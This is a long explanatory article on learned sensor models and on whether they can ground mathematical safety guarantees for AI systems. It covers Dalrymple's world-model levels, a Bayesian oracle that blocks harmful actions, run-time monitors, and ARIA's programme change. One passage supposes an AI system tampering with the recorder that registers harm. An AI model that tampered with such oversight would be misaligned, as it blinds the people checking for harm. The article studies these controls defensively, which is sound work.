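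Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* to infer the masses, spins and positions of merging black holes from detector data. They trained a network on simulated signals to output a distribution over 15 unknowns (simulation-based inference), then drew proposals from it and weighted them using the explicit likelihood. Across 42 mergers, the median efficiency (effective samples divided by proposals) was 10.9% with one model of the signal and 4.4% with a slower, more detailed one. *BilbyFlow* (2026), which presents a newer tool for the same task, treats efficiencies above about 1% as good. With the slower signal model, the analysis took about 10 hours per merger, whereas standard methods would have taken months.

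Low efficiency is also a useful warning sign. Efficiency fell to about 0.001% when Dax and colleagues gave the network a burst of detector noise with no signal in it, and was about 0.01% on data they had deliberately corrupted to mislead the network.

High efficiency doesn't show that the network has found every plausible state. Suppose the correct posterior gives a 30% probability to a glass door at 1.8 m and 70% to a clear path to the wall at 9 m, but the network proposes distances near 1.8 m only once in a million times. With 10,000 proposals, there is a 99% chance that none falls near the door. All the weights are then nearly equal, so the efficiency is high, and the software assigns near certainty to a clear path. In the remaining 1% of runs, a single proposal lands near the door and gets almost all the weight, so the software assigns a 98% probability to a door. By the 3/n rule, the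 robot would need about 3 million proposals to have a 95% chance of getting at least one near the door.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that the number of samples needed is roughly e raised to the relative entropy of the posterior from the proposals, if the logarithms of the weights don't vary much across the posterior. For 20 independent quantities, a network that is off by one standard deviation in each needs on the order of 20,000 proposals, and one that is off by two standard deviations needs about 10¹⁷. They also proved that the usual check, which estimates the variance from the weights, can pass long before the answer is right. They prefer to check the largest weight's share of the total, but give an example, much like the glass door, in which this check also fails.

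Reserving some proposals for states the network considers unlikely partly solves this problem. *Simulation-based inference for gravitational-wave cosmology* (2026) draws 60% of its proposals from the network, 30% from a widened version of it, and 10% from a uniform distribution over everything the prior allows. In the corridor, spreading 10% of 10,000 proposals uniformly over 50 m would put about eight within 0.2 m of the door, which is enough to find it. With ten unknowns of similar precision, a uniform proposal would land in the right place with probability of about 10⁻²¹, so this method works only for states with few unknowns.

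The choice of training loss also matters. Dax and colleagues minimised the relative entropy of the true posterior from the network's distribution, which becomes infinite if the network gives zero probability to a possible state. They say this ensures that the network doesn't miss secondary peaks, but the loss stays finite even if the network gives a peak a probability of one in a million. In the glass-door example, their loss would be about 3.5. The reverse loss would be only 0.36, because it averages over the network's own proposals, which hardly ever include the door.

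In *Learning to Bias*, Srivastava and Darve (2026) trained a network with the reverse loss to make proposals for a particle filter. In simulations of a robot that measured its distance and direction to four landmarks, an ordinary filter with 10,000 particles had an effective sample size of 8. The network raised it to 2,290 and increased computing time by about 25%. The filter's 90% region contained the true state 84% of the time with the network, compared with 8% without it.

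A harder test had 20 unknowns and four distance readings that weren't labeled by landmark. With 50,000 particles, the effective sample size was a healthy 6,584, but the 90% region contained the true state only 18% of the time. Srivastava and Darve computed this region by fitting one Gaussian to the particles, which only roughly describes a posterior with several peaks. But a simpler filter that treats the posterior as Gaussian had a 90% region that contained the true state 85% of the time, despite slightly larger errors.

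The importance weights correct errors in the network's proposals, but not errors in the sensor model. If the laser reads 0.3 m too long and the sensor model doesn't account for it, better proposals only make the software converge on the wrong distance sooner.

### Estimating physical parameters

A network can also supply a few numbers in an equation that engineers wrote. For example, it could look at a camera image of the wall and estimate the laser's noise σ for that surface. Engineers would train it on readings taken at known distances by minimising the average of

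ln σ + (z − x)² / (2σ²)

which is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian without its constant. The second term penalises a σ that is too small for the actual errors, and the first penalises one that is needlessly large.

The laboratory can check the network's σ for each surface by pointing the laser at a sample board. If the measured σ ranges from 0.08 m to 0.3 m, the software can restrict the network to that range. The network could still output 0.08 m for a surface where the noise is 0.3 m, but its σ would be at most about four times too small. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle tracker that has no neural network but similarly estimates its noise levels while running and limits the motion noise to realistic values.

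A model with few parameters may not need a network. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) trained a walking robot in simulation with a lidar noise model whose parameters came from tests of the actual sensor. The model has a beam 0.625° wide and range noise of 2 cm. Where a beam straddles the edge of an object, the reading disappears 5% of the time and mixes with the background distance 20% of the time. The paper used the model to generate training data rather than to infer a state, but an engineer could still check these numbers on a bench.

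### Correcting a physical model

When the physical equation is nearly right, a network can learn the remaining error. If h(x) is the reading that physics predicts for state x, engineers train a network r on the differences between real readings and h(x), then centre the sensor model on h(x) + r(x).

To limit the harm, the software can pass the network's output through a function that never exceeds a set value, such as

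predicted reading = h(x) + 0.05 × tanh(r(x))

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can't exceed 5 cm, whatever the network outputs. For a filter that measures the distance directly, a wrong correction can shift the estimate by at most 5 cm, so an engineer could add 5 cm to the 0.53 m protection level. The same limit means the network can't fully correct errors larger than 5 cm. If black walls make the laser read 12 cm too long, at least 7 cm of that error remains.

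*Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) uses a network to correct the filter's gain instead of the predicted reading. A non-linear version of the Kalman filter calculates the gain from its equations, and the network adds a correction. Training penalises large corrections, which makes them rare on the training data, but only a fixed limit rules them out on unfamiliar data.

In *Physically Embodied Gaussian Splatting* (Abou-Chakra, Rana and colleagues, 2024), a physics simulator predicts how objects on a table will move. The system renders the prediction, compares it with camera images and turns the difference into small forces on the simulated objects. Because the simulator applies these forces, a correction shouldn't push one object through another. In tests where a real robot pushed a single object, the average error was 1.4 cm, compared with 31.7 cm for the simulator alone. The size of the forces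 depends on a hand-tuned gain, not a likelihood, so the system doesn't calculate how uncertain the positions are.

### Replacing the likelihood

When nobody can write down a formula for p(z | x), a network can learn the distribution from pairs of states and readings. A common choice is a normalising flow, which turns simple random noise into realistic readings through a chain of steps. These steps are reversible, so the flow can compute the exact probability density it assigns to any reading. Engineers train the flow by maximising the average log-likelihood of the data. If the pairs come from a simulator, the network learns the simulator's behaviour, including its mistakes.

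If the true likelihood can be computed, but only slowly, engineers can check the network against it. *Neural likelihood estimators for flexible gravitational wave data analysis* (2025) weights each sample from the network's posterior by the ratio of the true likelihood to the learned one. If the effective sample size is too low, the software adds those samples to the training data and retrains the network. This check is not possible for a robot with a camera, because there is no true likelihood to compare with.

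Röstel and Bäuml (2026), in *Denoising Particle Filters*, learned a likelihood indirectly. They added random noise to the true state and trained a network to predict that noise from the noisy state and the reading. The prediction indicates the direction in which the state becomes more probable given the reading. Subtracting a prediction made without the reading leaves the direction in which the likelihood increases. The filter moves its particles in that direction and towards the states that a learned motion model predicts.

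They compared this filter with differentiable particle filters, whose motion and sensor models are networks trained together by passing the final error back through every time step. They also tested two general-purpose networks that read the whole history. In one simulated task, a robot arm pushed three cylinders around a table while an overhead camera provided an image in only 20% of time steps. They then reduced that share to 2% without retraining. The scores are the negative log-likelihood of the true state per dimension, so lower is better.

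| Method | Images in 20% of steps, as in training | Images in 2% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Röstel and Bäuml's filter | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Recurrent network | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Differentiable filter with reading-based proposals | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Transformer | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Basic differentiable filter | 13.7 | 13.2 |

Some of the deterioration is unavoidable, because any filter has less information when it receives fewer images. But the transformer nearly matched the best method under training conditions and was far worse than it under the new ones, so testing only under training conditions would have been misleading.

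Röstel and Bäuml also added a simulated position sensor with a known Gaussian likelihood to the filter, again without retraining, and this improved its estimates of position and orientation. This is an advantage for a safety argument, because an engineer could keep explicit models for the sensors that have them. However, the filter's settings can raise the learned likelihood to a power above one, the opposite of tempering, and Röstel and Bäuml chose not to correct for this. They evaluated the filter only in simulation, with 100 particles.

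Some methods replace the likelihood with a score that isn't a probability. *Particle Filtering with Generative Trajectory Models for State Estimation and Control* (2026) ranks particles by how similar their predicted image features are to the observed ones. This similarity score is a heuristic, like the endpoint model's score.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

A learned density can be high for readings unlike its training data. *Do deep generative models know what they don't know?*, by Nalisnick and colleagues, presented evidence of this in 2018. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) illustrates it with two flows, one trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles and the other on faces. Both give higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. The effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar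 ones.

Part of the explanation is that the most probable image needn't resemble a typical one. Suppose an image has 3,072 colour values, each with independent Gaussian noise around a mean. The image with every value at its mean has a density e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical image, yet the model would practically never produce it. A typicality test therefore flags images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low, just as an engineer should distrust an average NIS far below its expected value. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports large gains in detecting unfamiliar images with this test, though an unfamiliar image with an ordinary likelihood would still pass.

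Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs each image before the flow scores it, with larger perturbations for images less similar to a stored set of training images. The flow then assigns higher likelihoods to images like the training data than to unfamiliar ones, as it should. But this ordering also holds when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that the comparison with stored images accounts for much of the effect.

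A filter compares different states for the same reading, so it doesn't depend directly on whether unfamiliar readings score low overall. But a learned likelihood won't always be low for a scene unlike those in the network's training data, so a low score isn't a reliable way to detect such scenes.

### Replacing the filter's update

KalmanNet, introduced by Revach and colleagues, predicts the next state and reading as a Kalman filter does, then uses a recurrent network to choose the gain. Training minimises the squared error of the state estimate, so the method needs no figures for sensor or motion noise. The original version also produces no covariance, so it cannot be used to calculate a NEES, a NIS or a protection level.

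In *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation* (2024), Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues tested KalmanNet on real automotive radar data. It did worse than a classical filter that combines several motion models, and they called KalmanNet unsuited to safety-critical applications. Their 2026 version of KalmanNet has separate modules for radar, lidar and camera and estimates a covariance. On two public driving datasets, it was more accurate and stable than the original and came closer to classical filters, but still did worse than them.

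An added covariance can be wrong. If an engineer fixes the gain in advance, Heffes's equation gives the filter's actual variance, even when the gain is poor. For the corridor robot's first reading, a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.990 would give a standard deviation of 0.50 m instead of 0.0995 m. But if a network chooses the gain after seeing the reading, the gain depends on that reading's noise, and the equation is no longer exact.

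In *Recursive KalmanNet*, Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to estimate the part of the covariance that comes from noise. In their simulations, the resulting covariance matched the actual spread of errors, while another learned filter understated it. A French-language follow-up, also called *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025), changed the measurement noise between training and testing. The state estimates stayed close to those of the optimal Kalman filter, but the learned covariances did not always match the actual errors.

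Other networks go straight from images to a state. *SplatWAM* (Lu, Senthilkumar and colleagues, 2026) turns a few camera views into a 3D scene made of Gaussian blobs and predicts how it will change as a robot acts. The renderer can show the scene from any angle, so a person can compare the rendered image with a photograph. But the renderer outputs a single image with no noise model, so it doesn't give the probability of a real photograph if the scene were correct.

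### What verification can establish

Verification software can bound a network's output over a whole region of inputs. If a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), with a and b between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 0 and 2. Computing such ranges layer by layer gives limits that hold for every input in the region. The limits are often too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. For example, it computes a range of −1 to 1 for a − a, which is always 0.

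Exact methods track whether each unit in a network outputs zero or a positive value. Srivastava and Darve's larger proposal networks have about 1,500 such units, which allows up to 2¹⁵⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these combinations, but the work grows quickly with network size.

A proof of this kind could show that the estimated σ stays between 0.08 m and 0.3 m, although one line of code that clamps the output would guarantee the same range. It could also bound how fast a learned score changes between neighbouring poses, and an exhaustive search for the best scene would need that bound. It can't show that the output is correct, because nobody has a mathematical description of every image that contains a glass door.

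Calibration on held-out data addresses correctness statistically. The best-known method with a guarantee is conformal prediction:

1. Collect n cases that played no part in training, each with a known true distance.
2. Divide the error in each case by the standard deviation that the system reported.
3. Sort the results. For 95% coverage, take the one at rank 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. From then on, report the estimate plus or minus that number of standard deviations.

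With 999 cases, the engineer uses the 950th smallest result. If it is 2.9, the intervals extend 2.9 standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96. The guarantee requires only that the old cases and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds for any network and any error distribution. The new result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it falls within the interval at least 95% of the time.

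Exchangeability is a strong condition for a robot. If the 999 readings come from ten walls, the robot has seen only ten independent cases, and it needs at least 19 for a 95% guarantee. The guarantee also no longer holds when the robot moves to a building with different walls. Even when it holds, it is an average over all cases. If 1% of cases involve glass doors and the system gets every one wrong, it can still reach 95% by covering 96% of the others. For a failure rate of one in ten million, the method needs about ten million independent cases, so it has the same limit as testing when errors are rare.

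### Losing the ability to measure parts

The corridor laser's likelihood keeps the device, the travel of light and the scene separate, so engineers can measure the device once in a laboratory and use the result in every building. If the manufacturer replaces the laser, they can measure the new one on a bench and keep their survey of glass doors. A fully learned likelihood models all three together, so a new laser may also require new readings from the corridors.

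The separation also reduces testing. Suppose five factors affect a reading, such as distance, wall colour, temperature, angle and fog, and an engineer wants to try ten values of each. If the engineer knows from physics how the effects combine, varying one factor at a time takes about 50 settings. If a network may have learned any interaction among the factors, the engineer has to test all 100,000 combinations.

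A learned model also makes it harder to diagnose the sources of error. The corridor laser's uncertainty budget identified the wall's colour and finish as a source of uncertainty, so an engineer would know to test more walls. Tests of a learned model's final error measure only the total, not how much each source contributes.

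## Whether a guarantee for an AI system can rest on sensor models

A safety guarantee for the corridor robot depends on several claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. Listing them shows a reviewer how much of the guarantee depends on the sensor model and which claims would still make sense for a more general AI system.

### The chain of claims for the corridor robot

Suppose the robot drives at up to 1 m/s, reads its laser ten times a second and brakes at 1 m/s². It can travel 0.1 m between readings and needs 0.5 m to stop, so it may drive on only if the wall is at least 0.6 m away. The software's estimate of that distance has a protection level of 0.53 m, so to be safe the robot must brake unless the estimate is above 1.13 m. The failure rates in the table are illustrative.

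| Claim | Evidence a reviewer would need | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The laser's sensor model holds in the buildings where the robot works | laboratory tests of the laser and a survey of the buildings | a glass door on one run in 1,000 |
| The software computes the posterior accurately | a proof or error bound for the actual algorithm | negligible for a simple Kalman filter |
| The true distance is within 0.53 m of the estimate | an overbound on the laser's errors | one run in ten million |
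| The robot stops in time from every distance within that bound | a machine-checked proof and tests of the brakes | none, if the brakes work |
| A monitor stops the robot where the sensor model fails | trials of a sonar with real glass doors | the sonar misses one glass door in 10,000 |

The sonar misses a glass door on one run in ten million, and adding the risk that the distance bound fails brings the total to two in ten million. This total is an upper limit even if the failures are related. If the survey was wrong and glass doors turn up on one run in 100, the total rises to 1.1 in a million, and checking the proof would not reveal the mistake.

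The guarantee depends on accurate computation. A filter that treats the laser's readings as independent, although they share most of their error, would shrink the protection level to about 0.05 m after 100 readings, and the proof would then start from a false bound. A particle filter is also certain to be accurate only as the number of guesses grows without limit. Dalrymple and colleagues require more than eventual convergence for a strong guarantee, because they want to know how much a verifier has covered after a finite time.

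The bound also has to be on a physical quantity. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, describes a model's internal state as a summary of past data that need not equal the physical state. A model that predicts rewards can represent two histories identically even when they differ in a fact that decides whether an action is safe. An engineer can't convert an interval around such a summary into metres without another model, which would need its own evidence.

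The proof is becoming the easiest part of the guarantee, because AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs. For the corridor, the proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, but it has to cover every distance the bound allows, not just the estimated one.

The monitor needs information that the laser doesn't provide, so the table relies on a sonar. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the car is still in the conditions its world model assumes. If it isn't, a backup system takes over, with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

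### Where the error rate would come from

Dalrymple and colleagues' error budget, (1 − ε)ⁿ, extends such a guarantee over n steps, where ε is the probability that the world model is wrong at each step. The table shows what different values of ε imply at ten steps a second, and how much failure-free testing the 3/n rule would require to demonstrate each value.

| ε per step | Bound for one hour | Bound for eight hours | Testing needed |
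|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 96.5% | 75% | 83 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.96% | 99.7% | about a year |
| 2.8 in a trillion | 99.99999% | 99.9999% | about 3,400 years |

The last row corresponds to one failure in ten million hours. These percentages are lower bounds on safety because they count every model error as an accident, although many errors do no harm.

No sensor model is exactly right, so "wrong" has to mean something a tester can count, such as an error larger than the protection level. The formula needs the probability that the model becomes wrong at a step, given that it was right until then, which can be much lower than the fraction of readings on which it is wrong. Suppose the robot meets a glass door once in 100 hours, and each encounter lasts ten seconds. The model is then wrong on one reading in 36,000, and putting that figure into the formula gives a bound of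 37% for an hour, even though the chance of meeting a door in that hour is only 1%. The probability of becoming wrong at a step is about one in 3.6 million, which gives a bound of 99%.

Laboratory tests can give the part of ε that comes from the device, and a survey can give the part that comes from known hazards in the buildings. Unlisted causes show up only in operation.

The AI system's choices also affect ε. Wang and colleagues note that planning can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 routes, and the model overlooks an obstacle on an average of one route in 1,000. If overlooking an obstacle makes a route look the shortest, the planner picks such a route whenever the 1,000 include one, which happens about 63% of the time. A tester who drove routes at random would measure a failure rate of only 0.1%. Engineers therefore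 have to measure ε on the actions the system chooses, and measure it again whenever they install a more capable planner.

### Sensor models on the scale of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column shows where sensor models fall on that scale.

| Level | World model | Nearest sensor model |
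|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | a classifier's labels |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | a likelihood learned by a normalising flow |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, which people test against their own | learned sensor equations that engineers compare with the beam model |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | the beam model with measured weights |
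| 4 | models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | photon noise in a camera pixel comes closest |
| 5 | no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world | none |

They remark that an engineer may want to model sensors at Level 5, but this doesn't fit their definition of that level, which requires a guarantee to hold in all possible worlds. In some of those worlds, the laser returns 10 m whatever is in front of it, so no reading could ever show that the wall was far enough away. A likelihood gives such worlds a low probability or leaves them out, so it is an assumption about the world we live in.

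Level 5 suits properties of the software alone, such as a proof that the program never outputs a speed above 1 m/s, whatever the laser returns. Even this proof holds only if the processor runs the program correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

They probably meant the number loosely, since they write elsewhere that hand-built world models would reach Level 4 or 5, although Level 5 has no world model. A reasonable reading is that sensors deserve the strictest treatment available.

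Level 4, which requires a sound abstraction, is the highest realistic target. A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows everything that can really happen. "The laser returns a value between 0 and 50 m" is sound but too vague to be useful. "The reading is within 0.5 m of the nearest surface" is more useful, but it is false when the beam passes through glass. An engineer can make it sound by adding "unless the beam passes through glass", but then has to find out where the glass is. That takes a survey or another sensor, because the physics of glass can't show whether this corridor has a glass door.

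### Whether explicit assumptions help

Dalrymple and colleagues' best argument is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They don't claim that world models will be perfect. If testers approve a robot after 1,000 hours in a few buildings, they have assumed that other buildings have about as many glass doors. If that assumption is written as a number in a sensor model, a reviewer can question it, and a building manager who installs glass doors can see that the guarantee no longer applies.

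They also argue that any AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an AI system might cause a disaster with a model that is accurate about one weakness, while a guarantee needs a model that covers them all. People would also have to be able to audit the model used for the guarantee.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach has just moved the problem "around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing directly about each item.

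For the corridor robot, a sensor model replaces the question of whether the program will avoid the wall with the questions of how often the laser misses a wall and how common glass doors are. This is progress, because people who have never seen the program can answer both. For an AI system that gives medical advice, the new question is what will happen to each person who reads the advice, which is at least as hard to answer as the original question. Threat modelling can also be combined with sensor models, as it is in aviation's certified bounds.

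Other critics say that engineering models of physical systems give estimates, never guarantees. This is partly a disagreement about words, because Dalrymple and colleagues count a sound upper bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee. But an upper bound is sound only if its inputs are, and using a guess in a proof, such as a guess at the number of glass doors, doesn't make the guess more certain.

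The same critics argue that the main obstacle is often data on initial conditions, meaning the state of the world when the prediction starts. This objection bears most directly on sensor models, because collecting such data is their purpose. The corridor robot needs a distance, a speed and the positions of nearby obstacles, but predicting what a new virus would do to a particular person would take data on trillions of cells, and no instrument can collect most of it.

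Supporters reply that engineers can design machines to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which builds larger systems from simple components that come with proofs, including sensors with a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. A similar step in the corridor would be to stick opaque tape across every glass door at the height of the laser. This changes the world to fit the sensor model, and may be cheaper than improving it.

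The same reply applies to machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a piece of DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a narrower guarantee, that the machine cannot make certain pathogens. The machine already has the requested sequence in its memory, so it can compare the sequence with a list of pathogens without a sensor. The guarantee then covers only the pathogens on the list.

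### A car that is safe unless its sensors are wrong

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim defends provable safety with a deliberately narrow example. The car's software runs on a formally verified operating-system kernel. A neural network drives the car, but it doesn't need to be verified, because a small program with its own proof checks each command against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of rules for not causing accidents. If other road users obey the law and nothing unavoidable happens, the car causes an accident only when its sensors are wrong. Reliability engineering supplies the sensors' failure rate.

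A sensor model fits easily into this design. If the rules require a gap of 40 m, and the sensors measure 41 m with a protection level of 2 m, the checking program has to treat the gap as 39 m and slow the car down.

Manheim treats estimating engineering reliability as a solved problem, apart from deliberate attacks. That is reasonable for many hardware faults, such as a laser that stops firing. But how often a working sensor misses a pedestrian depends on fog, ice and whatever else is in the scene, so the rate has to be measured in the places where the car drives. In the Tempe crash, the sensors worked and the error arose in the software that processed their data. Manheim's guarantee would cover such a crash only if "sensors" included that software.

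Manheim's answer to deliberate attacks is largely legal. We don't blame a driver when someone else removed a stop sign, and a person who tricks a car into crashing can face criminal charges. This settles who is responsible, but passengers also want to know how often such crashes will happen. Laboratory tests can't measure that rate, because attackers choose when to act.

### A bound over many possible models

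An engineer who can't justify a single model can compare several. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use this idea to block dangerous actions. They call each candidate model a theory. Each theory has a posterior probability, based on the data so far, and predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Their method has four steps:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
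2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts.
4. Block the action if that probability is above a chosen limit.

Let P be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is among those kept at every step. This doesn't require independent data. As long as the true theory is kept, the true probability of harm is at most the one in step 3.

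Suppose the corridor robot has taken some laser and sonar readings and is considering whether to drive on.

| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor is clear | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.000001 |
| There is a glass door ahead, which may be closed | 0.3 | 0.049 | 0.5 |
| The laser is broken | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.004, the method keeps the clear-corridor and glass-door theories but drops the broken-laser theory. The bound on harm is therefore 50%, while the average over all three theories is 2.5%. If the limit is 10%, the method stops the robot, whereas a system that used the average would let it drive on. Because every theory has a prior of at least 0.1, the true theory stays in the kept set with probability at least 96%.

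This guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list. If nobody had thought of glass doors, the most probable theory would be that the corridor is clear, which predicts the laser's readings perfectly but is wrong about the danger. As with any wrong sensor model, more independent data only concentrate the posterior on the listed theories that predict the readings best, and those theories' predictions of harm can be far too low.

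A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it can require a lower threshold α. If a million theories share the prior equally, a 95% guarantee needs α below 5 in 100 million. The method then keeps theories with almost no support, and almost any action looks dangerous under at least one of them.

Bengio and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulated game, with 10,000 runs of up to 25 moves each. The player chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The method blocked almost every move when α was close to zero and allowed frequent explosions when α was close to one. The true theory was always among the candidates, so the game didn't test what happens when the candidates don't include it. Bengio and colleagues list open problems, including how to compute the posterior efficiently and how to allow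 for errors in a learned approximation of it.

### States that no sensor measures

Light takes about 3.3 nanoseconds to travel a metre in any building, so engineers can measure a laser in one building and use the result in another. No similarly fixed relationship connects a person's intentions to a camera image. Suppose 80% of pedestrians who are about to cross look towards the car, compared with 40% of those who aren't. A look then doubles the odds that the person will cross. In a town where people trust cars to stop, those about to cross may hardly look at all, and a look could lower the odds.

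Engineers also have no reference instrument for measuring people's intentions. They can check a laser's distance readings with a tape measure, but asking pedestrians what they intended only produces another report, which may be wrong or dishonest.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. Suppose the robot assumes that a person can walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. A robot moving at 1 m/s needs up to 1.1 seconds to stop, during which it covers 0.6 m and the person up to 2.2 m. With the protection level of 0.53 m, the robot has to start braking when it is about 3.3 m from the person. If it moves at 0.2 m/s, the distance falls to about 1.2 m. The proof no longer depends on the person's intentions, only on their position and maximum speed, which engineers can measure. However, the robot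 has to pass people slowly. It also can't prevent a person from walking into it after it has stopped, so the specification has to be that the robot is stationary at any contact.

Harm is harder to cover with a sensor model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a definition of harm may involve quantities nobody observes, such as how a group of wise people would hypothetically judge an outcome. A judgement that nobody makes can't cause a sensor reading, so there is no p(z | x) to measure.

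Recording harm doesn't remove the difficulty. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with one about when a recording system registers harm. While the recorder works, both theories predict the same data, so the data can't change their relative odds. If the recorder fails, or an AI system tampers with it, the data start to favour the theory about the recorder. This error resembles the laser's 0.3 m offset, but there is no equivalent of a tape measure to reveal it. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering as a harm, so that a cautious system would try to avoid the first instance.

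An AI assistant's sensor readings are mostly text. The probability that it receives an email saying a manager has approved a payment, when the manager has approved nothing, depends on how many fraudsters are active and what they have learned about the assistant. A digital signature gives the assistant something close to a sensor model for "this key signed the message", because forging one without the secret key is extremely unlikely. But the signature doesn't establish whether the manager held the key or understood the request, which still depends on how people behave.

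### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop tools for mathematical safety guarantees. Dalrymple launched the programme. Its original goals, set out in a thesis in early 2024, were to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under such guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

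In November 2025, ARIA dropped a plan to spend £18 million on developing specialised AI models for this work. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the money to the tools for writing and checking proofs, and extended these tools beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas.

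ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and prioritised cybersecurity, though the first-round projects continued. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and the need for secure software was especially urgent. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

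In May 2026, Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, acknowledged that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The new plan retains checks on sensor data, including run-time monitoring, which compares incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and reports anomalies that may affect safety. For physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. The tools should also handle uncertainty that no single probability can express, such as an unknown offset in a laser. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists theory teams whose aims include soundly over-approximating whole areas of application.

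Most of the new funding is going to work other than sensor models. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page describes a £20 million cybersecurity call that will fund three to six teams at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The teams must build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under explicit threat models and assumptions, and a separate team will attack the results.

Software is an easier place to start because a computer can read its own memory without inferring the contents from noisy measurements. These projects will test proofs and threat models but will reveal little about likelihoods. ARIA's stated reasons for the change were urgency and faster feedback, so it isn't evidence that sensor models had failed. Physical systems remain on Ammann's list of later applications, but the programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves about a year to certify a machine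 that relies on real sensors.
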